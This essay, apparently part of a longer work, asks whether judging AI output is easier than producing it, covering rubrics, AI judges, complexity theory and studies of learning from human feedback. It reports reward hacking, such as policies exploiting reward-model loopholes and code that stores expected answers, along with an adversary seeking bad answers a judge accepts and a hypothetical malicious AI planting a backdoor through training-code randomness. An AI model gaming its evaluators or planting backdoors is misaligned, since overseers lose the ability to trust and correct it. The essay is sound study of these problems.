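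Test suites for code leave more room for error because they cover only some of the possible inputs. If every list in the median example has an odd number of entries, a function that mishandles even-length lists will pass, and so will one that stores the expected answers instead of computing a median. The test program scores each result without human help, but the accuracy of its scores depends on the tests that someone chose.

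People also have to decide which problems are worth solving. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major open problems. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a flood of results from AI companies will bypass this process and damage the field.

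This resembles over-optimisation, except that it can happen even when the proof checker makes no mistakes. Mathematicians can end up understanding less of their subject than they otherwise would have, even if every theorem is true. The harm described in the declaration is a forecast, since the declaration presents no measurements of it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the objections to weaken over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Even the classification, which people wrote, was more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Nguyen thinks interpreting what an AI system produces may take a whole community, which isn't necessarily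 a flaw.

Buzzard's project has work left after a program has accepted the proof, because he also promised his funders a document that would let people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, and no program can check whether such a document helps its readers.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Rubrics are a middle option between a proof checker and a human judge. People write down criteria, such as whether a medical answer lists the side effects of each treatment it suggests, and a language model scores how well each result meets them. No person judges the individual results, but human judgement still enters through the criteria and through whatever the scoring model learned from people in its training.

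RLHF also spares people from judging most results. Yang and colleagues describe five levels of declining human supervision, and they put RLHF and rubrics on the same level because both turn human standards into a reusable evaluator. With a rubric, though, people can read the standards and correct them. The final level is an idealised system in which the tasks, the rewards and the policy develop together, though people may still supply the objectives, safety constraints and independent audits.

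A fixed rubric is easy to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write stories, rewarding each model on a single criterion such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. When models were trained on the whole rubric from the start, their reward also kept rising after the stories had stopped improving.

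Their remedy is to change the reward before the model can exploit it. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion, which gets half the total weight while the earlier ones share the rest. When they add the third criterion, for example, it gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each.

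Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, the same method improved the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric.

The story result is the stronger evidence, because people made the comparisons. For the health experiment, Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's marking criteria, so training and testing used much the same standards. The starting model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and even after training it lost to an untrained model twice its size in 60% of comparisons. An AI judge made those comparisons, and its verdicts call for caution because Li and colleagues found that such judges undervalue expert prose.

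Paired comparisons mattered more for stories than for health. Replacing them with absolute marks cut the story model's win rate over the original model on one benchmark from 73.9% to 55.7%, but made little difference for health. Motwani and colleagues think this is because it is fairly clear whether an answer lists all the side effects, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether a story has a clear plot. Like the human judges in earlier studies, the AI judge was more useful when it compared pieces of subjective work than when it gave each one a mark.

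A model can write the criteria instead of people. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of image generation, starts with pairs of pictures in which people have chosen the better one. A model writes a rubric to explain each choice, and a separate step checks whether the rubric leads a judge to the same choice. The method revises or discards rubrics that fail and merges the rest into one, which a frozen AI judge then applies to new pictures. With these rubrics, GPT-5's agreement with human preferences on one large collection of image pairs rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. An image model trained on the judge's verdicts improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their descriptions. The method still needs human verdicts, but only a small number, so it comes close to RLHF with far less human labour. However, the judge still disagrees with people on almost a quarter of the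 pairs.

A rubric therefore replaces the person who judges each result, but it doesn't give the certainty of a proof checker. A model trained against an AI judge can also learn to score well with the judge instead of doing the task well.

### Sorting tasks by two questions

Which source of reward suits a task depends largely on whether anyone can do it and whether a program can check the result.

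| | A program can check the result | No program can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can do the task** | Write a function that returns the median of a list | Write a short, dry email in one's own style |
| **Nobody can do the task** | Fit 11 hexagons into a smaller hexagon than anyone has managed | Make the one-legged robot Hopper do an elegant backflip |

For the median function, developers can use demonstrations, tests or both. There is no test for the email, but its author can supply examples as well as judgements. The hexagon problem has no demonstration to copy, but measuring a solution with a ruler is better than asking a person to judge it. The argument for human judgements applies only to the backflip, and it would not apply there if the backflip didn't have to be elegant.

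Many projects fall into more than one cell. A program can check a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but a reader has to judge whether a textbook on the subject makes sense.

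## Whether judging a result is easier than producing it

Judging a textbook is easier than writing one, though parts of it may still be too hard for a reader to judge. A reader who couldn't write the book can tell that the third chapter relies on a term the author never defined, but she may have no idea whether the proof in the ninth chapter is right.

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Even if this is true, people may not be able to do the judging that training on judgements requires. Suppose judging always takes 1% of the work of producing. A person with 10 hours to spare can then judge anything that takes up to 1,000 hours to produce. If a machine produces something that would take people 100,000 hours, judging it would take 1,000 hours, far more than she has, even though judging is still a hundred times easier than producing.

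Mathematicians already run into this limit. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field, even after hearing their authors explain them. He had to trust the authors and whoever else had read the papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, but her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. He was writing the day after the release, so she may have worked through it since. Reading a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but reading this one was still too hard, at least at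 first, for one of the people best qualified to do it.

The relative claim helps settle whether to delegate a task. A buyer may never notice some of a refrigerator's faults, but she is still right to buy it unless building a better one herself would be easier than noticing them. Defenders of the claim often have choices like this in mind. Someone who trains a machine on her judgements needs more than the relative claim, because training reinforces whatever she rates highly, including results with faults she can't see.

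### Sports, smartphones and peer review

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's research strategy at the time, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. One of his examples is sport, where a game is only worth watching if most of the audience can tell who is ahead, yet there is little point in holding a competition unless the best players can do what the audience cannot. Another is consumer products, where comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even for fuzzy qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold.

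For jobs, Leike's argument is indirect. Companies spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend on their work. If these evaluations contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped evaluations should outcompete the rest.

His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, so the authors spend over 80 times as long as the reviewers. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight.

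How impressive 77% is depends on how often the committees would agree by luck. Suppose each accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees deciding at random would then agree on

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of them. With 77% agreement, 23 papers in every 100 get different verdicts. Each committee accepts 25, and about 13.5 of these are the same papers, compared with about 6 if both had chosen at random. The reviews therefore contain real information, but almost half of the papers that one committee accepts would be rejected by the other.

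Leike calls the agreement much higher than the 70% to 80% he gives for people who judged language models' answers for OpenAI, but the 77% figure falls within that range and only the 94% figure is much higher. If OpenAI's judges were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed only 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement was arguably more impressive than the committees'. Two committees can also agree because they make the same mistake. Leike acknowledges that papers accepted by NeurIPS may not advance human knowledge, and he claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets accepted.

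He wants the principle to hold for alignment research too, so that people can check the research that AI systems produce. He argues that if it didn't hold, human researchers would also be in trouble, because anyone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince the others. This argument is a reason to hope that alignment research is easy to evaluate, but it isn't evidence that it is.

### Where producing is easier

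Leike also gives exceptions, where producing a result is easier than judging it. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours. It is easy to hash a picture of a dog, which means running it through a function that turns any file into a short, random-looking string. Nobody can feasibly tell from the string alone that it came from a picture of a dog.

In the case of the hash, the producer knows something that the judge doesn't. The same is true when the task is to write down the product of two primes. Someone who picks 89 and 97 needs one multiplication to get 8,633. A judge who sees only 8,633 may have to try two dozen primes before she finds a factor, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the search becomes hopeless. If she asks to see the factors as well, her job is easy again. She could likewise ask for the dog picture and hash it herself. Leike and colleagues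 proposed the same remedy for the bridge inspector, who had to explain the verdict as well as give it. The remedy works when a short piece of evidence would settle the matter.

Code may be an exception when the judge can't run it. Normally a person can test a program by running it, but if it might contain a trojan (harmful code hidden inside something useful), she has to look for the danger by reading the code. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

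Nutritional supplements are a milder case. Many don't contain what their labels promise, and buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment, so they go by how they feel after taking them. Leike observes that low-quality products often flood such markets. The contrast with smartphones suggests a problem with his other examples too. People mostly encounter tasks for which judging is manageable, partly because they avoid the others. Sports that nobody could follow would have no audience, and companies are unlikely to create jobs whose results they can't assess.

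### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes this selection effect his main objection. He thinks the belief that verification is easier than generation comes from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. That claim is much less impressive if it applies only to problems that are easy to check.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But computer scientists have proved that checking the result is impossible in general, as no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

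Paul Christiano replied that the example depends on unclear cases, which a judge can refuse. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily meet the request with a twelve-inch pile. If he delivers one of 6.000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but she can instead ask him to make it taller. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts may receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. She can't tell whether it halts, so she sends it back and asks for another.

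This answers the halting example as a practical objection. A judge doesn't need to be right about every possible result if she can reject what she doesn't understand. But when the task is beyond human ability, she can end up rejecting good work. A judge who rejected every move she couldn't follow would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, she could wait for the end of the game and judge by the result. Where she can't wait for a clear outcome, the rule limits the machine to work whose merits people can already see.

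Wentworth replied that an adversary wouldn't submit borderline cases. It would look for results that seem clear to the judge but are bad, and she has no reason to send those back.

### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them

Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He said almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write either if including an error carried the same penalty. He made the same point about fraud investigators, who don't catch every case but have a meaningful chance of catching any particular one. He thinks a meaningful chance is what people need to delegate work to AI.

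Christiano accepted that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He explained that an attacker can put all his effort into one hidden weakness, while the defender has to watch every part of the program. But once somebody points to a weakness, confirming it is usually easy. He looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone explained it. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work and leave a person to confirm them.

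Another participant objected that confirming a flaw is a different task from confirming that there are none. The difference shows in the logic. Let $F(x, f)$ mean that $f$ is a genuine flaw in program $x$. To show that the program is flawed, a critic has to establish

$$\exists f.\; F(x, f)$$

and a single example is enough. To show that it is sound, someone has to establish

$$\forall f.\; \neg F(x, f)$$

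which says that nothing anyone could point to is a genuine flaw. A critic may find a flaw, the programmer may fix it, and the critic may find another. If the critic eventually finds nothing more, either the program is sound or the critic has reached the limit of its ability. The repairs can also conflict. A doctor can easily design a test for a disease that never raises a false alarm, or one that never misses a case, but it is much harder to design one that does neither.

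Christiano also asked for an example of a program whose weakness is hard to confirm even after someone points it out, because he hadn't seen one. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such programs even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano thought the question could still be tested. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common each kind is. With software, they can also let the person who claims to have found a weakness attack the program, and a successful attack confirms the claim even if nobody followed the reasoning.

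How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. If the person teaching Hopper to do a backflip overlooks a clumsy landing, the backflip is slightly clumsy, so a judge who catches most clumsy landings is good enough. In a program that controls a bank's payments, one missed weakness may do more harm than many visible faults.

Problems with everyday objects can take longer to notice. Wentworth gave the example of a chair and desk that put the user's neck at an awkward angle. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the chair holds her up, but the sore neck comes hours later, and tracing it to the furniture takes some investigation. He concedes that people can easily outsource whatever is easy to verify, but says this rarely includes everything they care about.

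### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Training is a search for results that the judge accepts, so it also rewards wrong results that she accepts by mistake, even if nothing in the machine resembles an intention to deceive. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and rejects 99% of wrong ones. If a machine gets 900 of 1,000 attempts right on an easy task, she accepts those 900 and one of the 100 wrong answers, so almost everything she accepts is right.

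If the same judge evaluates a task so hard that the machine is right once in 10,000 attempts, she accepts the one right answer and about 100 of the 9,999 wrong ones. About 99% of the answers she accepts are then wrong, although she is as careful as before. Training that makes accepted answers more probable will mostly reinforce the wrong ones. The judge has to be more accurate as tasks get harder, and the argument for using judgements is meant to apply to tasks that nobody can perform.

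An adversary makes matters worse, because it chooses the answers. The 99% is an average over ordinary wrong answers, and it may hide a kind of error that the judge never notices. In Irving and colleagues' notation, $H(q, x)$ means that the human accepts answer $x$ to question $q$. If $G(q, x)$ means that the answer is actually good, the adversary needs only

$$\exists x.\; H(q, x) \wedge \neg G(q, x)$$

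which is to say that one bad answer exists that the human would accept, and that the adversary can find it. The judge's average accuracy reveals little about whether there is such an answer.

Leike calls this an important caveat to his own claim. Go programs that play far better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In a hypothetical case closer to alignment research, a malicious AI system writes code for training another model and secretly controls the code's source of random numbers. It can choose those numbers to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read every line and find nothing wrong. Leike still thinks such results might be easier to evaluate than to generate, but that relative advantage wouldn't help this reviewer.

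### What complexity theory supports

Leike's first example was formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates this with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up $300 \times 299 / 2 = 44{,}850$ pairs of people. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try.

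Nobody has proved that no such method exists. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several other famous problems by then. Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, but Aaronson is more hopeful. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) quote him as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

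Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on the question from opposite sides. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has $n$ statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to make every condition hold. Checking a proposed solution means reading down the list. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts, which doubles with each added statement. The hypothesis allowed for cleverer methods but held that every one of them needs at least

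$$2^{cn}$$

steps for some fixed $c$ above zero, so that each added statement would still multiply the work by a constant factor. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, and this exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any choice of $c$. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered, also beats the hypothesised limit and counts all the solutions. Both results have proofs in Lean.

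The refutation narrows the theoretical gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution, but the new running time still grows far faster than the time needed for checking. The algorithm also gives no new result for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. And it offers no practical help with 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ statements and conditions, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

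In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result means that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant, whose definition looks almost the same. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the October refutation, 95% after it, and 96% after the November proofs.

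None of this changes much for a human judge. In complexity theory, checking counts as easy if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By this definition, even a proof too long for anyone to read can be easy to check. As Wentworth's objection implies, the theory also starts from problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that writing a good story or a safe program is one of them.

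Judging an answer can take far less work than finding one, whether or not P equals NP. If P equals NP, the fast search methods that follow would still need the checking procedure written as a program, and nobody can write out a person's taste. If the only way to use a judge is to ask her, and she would accept exactly one of $N$ answers, finding that answer takes $(N+1)/2$ questions on average, while confirming it takes one. For a million answers, that is about 500,000 questions against one. This gap is certain, but it only concerns finding an answer she would accept, which may be wrong.

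In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow asks what P = NP would let anyone do, besides break codes, that they can't already do by other means. AI systems now find proofs he once expected to stay out of reach, even though they have no fast general method for solving NP problems. Search is becoming less of a limit for these systems, so more depends on checking the results.

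### Models as writers and as judges

Researchers can't determine from theory whether someone who is bad at a task can judge it well, so they have to measure it. Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can test them at both answering and judging on hundreds of questions.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that models that wrote better answers were also better judges. The researchers ranked 15 models as writers by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. They ranked the same models as judges by how often each agreed with GPT-4o when judging pairs of answers. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship, was 0.84 on a set of mostly open-ended requests, 0.94 on a more mixed set and 0.97 on a set of harder,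 more technical ones.

The correlation was much lower before the researchers discarded the comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers. These made up 58% of the open-ended set and 51% of the technical one. Liu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the answers were too alike or GPT-4o was guessing. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means the strong result holds only for the clearer comparisons. GPT-4o's verdicts were also the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would rank higher in both.

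A high correlation doesn't show whether judging or producing is easier. If three students score 20, 40 and 60 as writers and 70, 80 and 90 as judges, their rankings match perfectly, and all three judge better than they write. If the scores were swapped, the rankings would still match, but all three would write better than they judge. Earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite found gaps in both directions. Some models could write answers they couldn't evaluate, and some rejected their own solutions to mathematics problems. On some other tasks, verification was easier for models than generation.

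The correlation suggests that weak performers tend to be weaker judges than strong performers. This counts against relying on human judgements for tasks nobody can perform, although a weaker judge may still be good enough.

### Judging what one could not have fixed

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, addressed the question more directly by comparing a model's verdicts on problems it could and couldn't solve. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, inserted an error into each answer in four different ways, producing 2,000 flawed answers. In one, an instruction to delete a database's inactive accounts became an instruction to delete every account.

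Two models then tried to repair each answer, once without help and once with a comment that explained how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 86.3% of the time without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, succeeded 42.7% of the time without the comment and 77.9% with it.

For the test of judging, the researchers chose questions on which Qwen had repaired the error with the comment but not without it. Each gave them a pair of answers in which only one was repaired, so they knew the right choice. They showed the pairs to Gemini 3 Flash and divided the results by how Gemini had done on the same questions:

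| Questions on which Gemini 3 Flash | Chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|
| could repair the error alone | 87.7% |
| could repair it only with the comment | 72.2% |

The difference of 15.5 percentage points supports the researchers' hypothesis that a model struggles to evaluate what it can't improve. But the lower figure also supports the view that judging a result is easier than producing it. On errors it had failed to repair by itself, Gemini still picked the repaired answer almost three times out of four, even though it could call a tie.

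The comparison doesn't prove that the inability caused the bad verdicts. Some errors are probably harder than others for any model to notice, which would lower both scores. The 72.2% figure also comes from at most 205 questions, so chance alone could have moved it by six points or more. The same model inserted the errors, tried to repair them and judged the repairs, so another set of models might produce a different gap.

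A model's ability to pick the better answer can depend heavily on what else differs between the two. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared original answers with almost identical versions containing an inserted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. It then compared pairs rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash, in which only the version written with the comment had fixed the error, and chose the fixed version only 54.6% of the time. Selecting pairs this way left the harder errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the judge favoured changes of style over changes of substance, and that the rewriting model made more stylistic changes when it had no comment to direct it.

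On the pairs that Qwen had rewritten, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81% of the time, and Qwen itself 67.6%. A human expert judging a beginner's essay is also more capable than the writer. Someone judging work that no person could produce lacks that advantage, as Qwen did with its own rewrites, and may be less capable than whatever produced the work.

### From models to people

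People plausibly show a similar pattern, because repairing an error and recognising a repair both require knowing what is wrong. In the literary experiment described earlier, trained writers agreed with one another about quality far more often than general readers did, which is consistent with this. But agreement about the quality of fiction partly reflects shared taste, which writing courses teach along with skill. To separate taste from skill, researchers would have to score the same people on both producing and judging work with a known right answer.

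The gap is unlikely to be the same size for people as for the models. A person can open a reference book, ask a colleague or take another day, whereas the model in this experiment relied on its existing knowledge. People also tire and struggle to compare long answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to have people make the same comparisons as the models but gave up, because the answers covered too many subjects and were too long to keep track of small details. One of their two annotators specialised in code and mathematics. The annotators could confirm that a revision had fixed a known error, which was a simpler task, but they said they couldn't guarantee that it had introduced no new ones.

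People may also notice things that models miss. The researchers collected real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and kept the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. When given the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. For Qwen the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are rough, because a model judged whether each problem had been resolved, and its verdicts on these conversations matched a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. In the experiment with inserted errors, where the model's verdicts matched people's much better, even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the success rate by 3 to 10 points.

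A user who can't program may write such a comment because the code crashed. She can notice a crash without programming skill, but only by running the code. If the code might do damage as soon as it runs, she has to judge it by reading it, and then her lack of skill matters.

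## Whether judgements train better systems than demonstrations

A judge who misses some errors may still teach a machine more than she could by demonstrating the task. To test this, researchers could give two groups of people the same number of hours, ask one group to demonstrate and the other to judge, and train the same policy on what each group produced. It is easier to start from demonstrations, add judgements and measure the improvement, as most studies do, but then the system with judgements has also had more human help. Because these studies need demonstrations for comparison, they choose tasks that people can perform. Their results can therefore show that judgements are preferable, but not that they are necessary.

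### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) came fairly close to the ideal test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained policies on demonstrations alone, on judgements alone and on both, and hid the game score from all of them. An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations by playing each game three to nine times. The judgements were comparisons of 1.7-second clips, up to 6,800 per game. In most runs, a program with access to the score made the comparisons in place of a person.

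The combined method works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the tester.
2. Let this policy play, and compare pairs of clips from its attempts.
3. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, while still pushing it towards the tester's moves, and keep comparing new clips.

The table shows average scores after training with all 6,800 comparisons. For the last column, the researchers also turned the demonstrations into extra comparisons by assuming the tester's clips were better than those of the first copied policy.

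| Game | Human tester | Judgements only | Demonstrations and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

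Policies trained on both demonstrations and judgements outscored imitation learning in every game except Private Eye, and in six games even the fewest comparisons were enough. (The abstract's figure of seven is the number of games in which about 1,000 comparisons were enough.) But imitation learning does badly on most Atari games, so it was a weak baseline. The policies trained on both still scored below the tester in six of the nine games, often far below. Part of the problem was the learning algorithm, which reached only 21,800 in Q*bert even when it trained on the demonstrations and the real score.

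Ibarz and colleagues call the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the human tester was poor at both games, losing at Pong by an average of eight points. Training on judgements alone worked just as well in Pong. In Enduro it worked better, because copying the tester's mediocre driving limited the policy trained on both demonstrations and judgements. As the argument for judgements predicts, people could recognise good play in these games without being able to play well themselves.

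Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are a serious problem for that argument. A player of Montezuma's Revenge has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. A policy that starts at random never gets that far, so nearly all its clips look equally bad to the judge. Training on judgements alone made no progress in either game. The demonstrations took the policy to parts of the game where its attempts differed in quality, which made comparisons useful.

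Demonstrations also saved time, typically halving the human hours needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q*bert, the policy did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. At the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 would take about nine hours. The 1,100 would take an hour and a half, and the tester's games lasted 84 minutes. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, made a clear difference.

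When contractors replaced the program as judges, the results were similar in most games, better in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips where the player died, even though dying costs no points, and the policy became passive. The contractors also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

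Judging throughout training also mattered. When the researchers trained a new policy on a finished reward model without further comparisons, the policy exploited loopholes in the reward model in three games. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its real score collapsed. With fresh comparisons, a judge could mark down a loophole as soon as the policy began to use it.

### Teaching robots that are hard to steer

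The Atari tester needed only a games controller, but the 15 participants in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) had to steer a robot arm with seven joints from a keyboard. The arm had to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function from them. In the other, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred.

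The researchers had chosen these amounts so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated person. With real people, DemPref did better. Participants preferred both its robot's performance and the system itself for training robots in future (p = 0.02 for each). Several said they had found the arm hard to control. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target, because the algorithm had overestimated how much participants wanted to avoid the block. In one test layout, the block was closer to the robot than it had been during training.

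Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, and one participant had trouble telling what the two movements were meant to show. DemPref used a demonstration as well as judgements, so the study supports adding judgements to a poor demonstration over collecting more poor demonstrations. It doesn't show that judgements alone would have been enough.

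In simulations by Palan and colleagues, the algorithm estimated the true reward function as accurately after one demonstration and 10 questions as after 20 to 35 questions with no demonstration. Three demonstrations were better than one in driving and lunar landing tasks, but worse for the arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. As with the participants, though on a smaller scale, more data from someone who struggles with the task can make the inferred goal less accurate.

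Even skilled demonstrators may not show the behaviour they want from a system. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did. A system that copied their driving would have learned a style they disliked as passengers, whereas it would have learned what they wanted if they had judged its own driving.

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, used human ratings to train a robot from a demonstration it couldn't copy directly. The task was the backflip that Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had learned from comparisons in 2017. A person watched short clips of Hopper beside matching clips from a video of a backflip and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions became the reward. The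 video contained no joint forces, so behaviour cloning had no actions to copy, but the person rating the clips worked out which of Hopper's movements corresponded to those in the video.

With 350 ratings made against a video, Hopper did two backflips in eight seconds and earned 3,365 points on a hand-written backflip reward. With 350 comparisons and no video, it did one backflip and earned 2,064 points. The video gave the judge a fixed standard, which may explain why ratings worked here even though people usually compare more consistently than they rate. But the video showed another Hopper that had trained on the hand-written reward, so someone had already solved the task another way. That Hopper also did two backflips, and it earned 19,860 points. The study reports only the best attempt from each method, so luck is hard to rule out.

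Gandhi and colleagues then used a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, and after 365 ratings Hopper could do one. A gymnast can show what a backflip looks like even though she can't demonstrate how to move Hopper's joints. Whether anybody can demonstrate a task therefore depends on whether the machine has to copy the actions or only the result.

### Summaries and answers to users

The two best-known comparisons for language models come from OpenAI. In both, the company first trained a model on human-written text and then trained it further on judgements.

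In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and the summaries that posters had written for them. Hired judges then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the model further with RLHF.

To measure quality, judges compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half the time. A supervised model with about 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) won 43% of the time. A model a tenth of that size surpassed the posters, winning 61% of the time, after it had learned to copy their summaries and then been trained on judgements.

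Some of this advantage came from length, because the models trained on judgements wrote longer summaries. The larger of these two models had 6.7 billion parameters, and length explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. After a correction for length, judges still preferred its summaries to those the posters wrote about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why imitation falls short. Supervised fine-tuning treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym the same way, as departures from the text to be copied. It also trains the model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones. This second problem may have been large, because the posters were writing quick notes for other Reddit users, and summaries by professional editors would have been harder to beat. A reviewer on the study's NeurIPS review page, *Learning to summarize with human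 feedback* (2020), described reference summaries of this kind as usually noisy.

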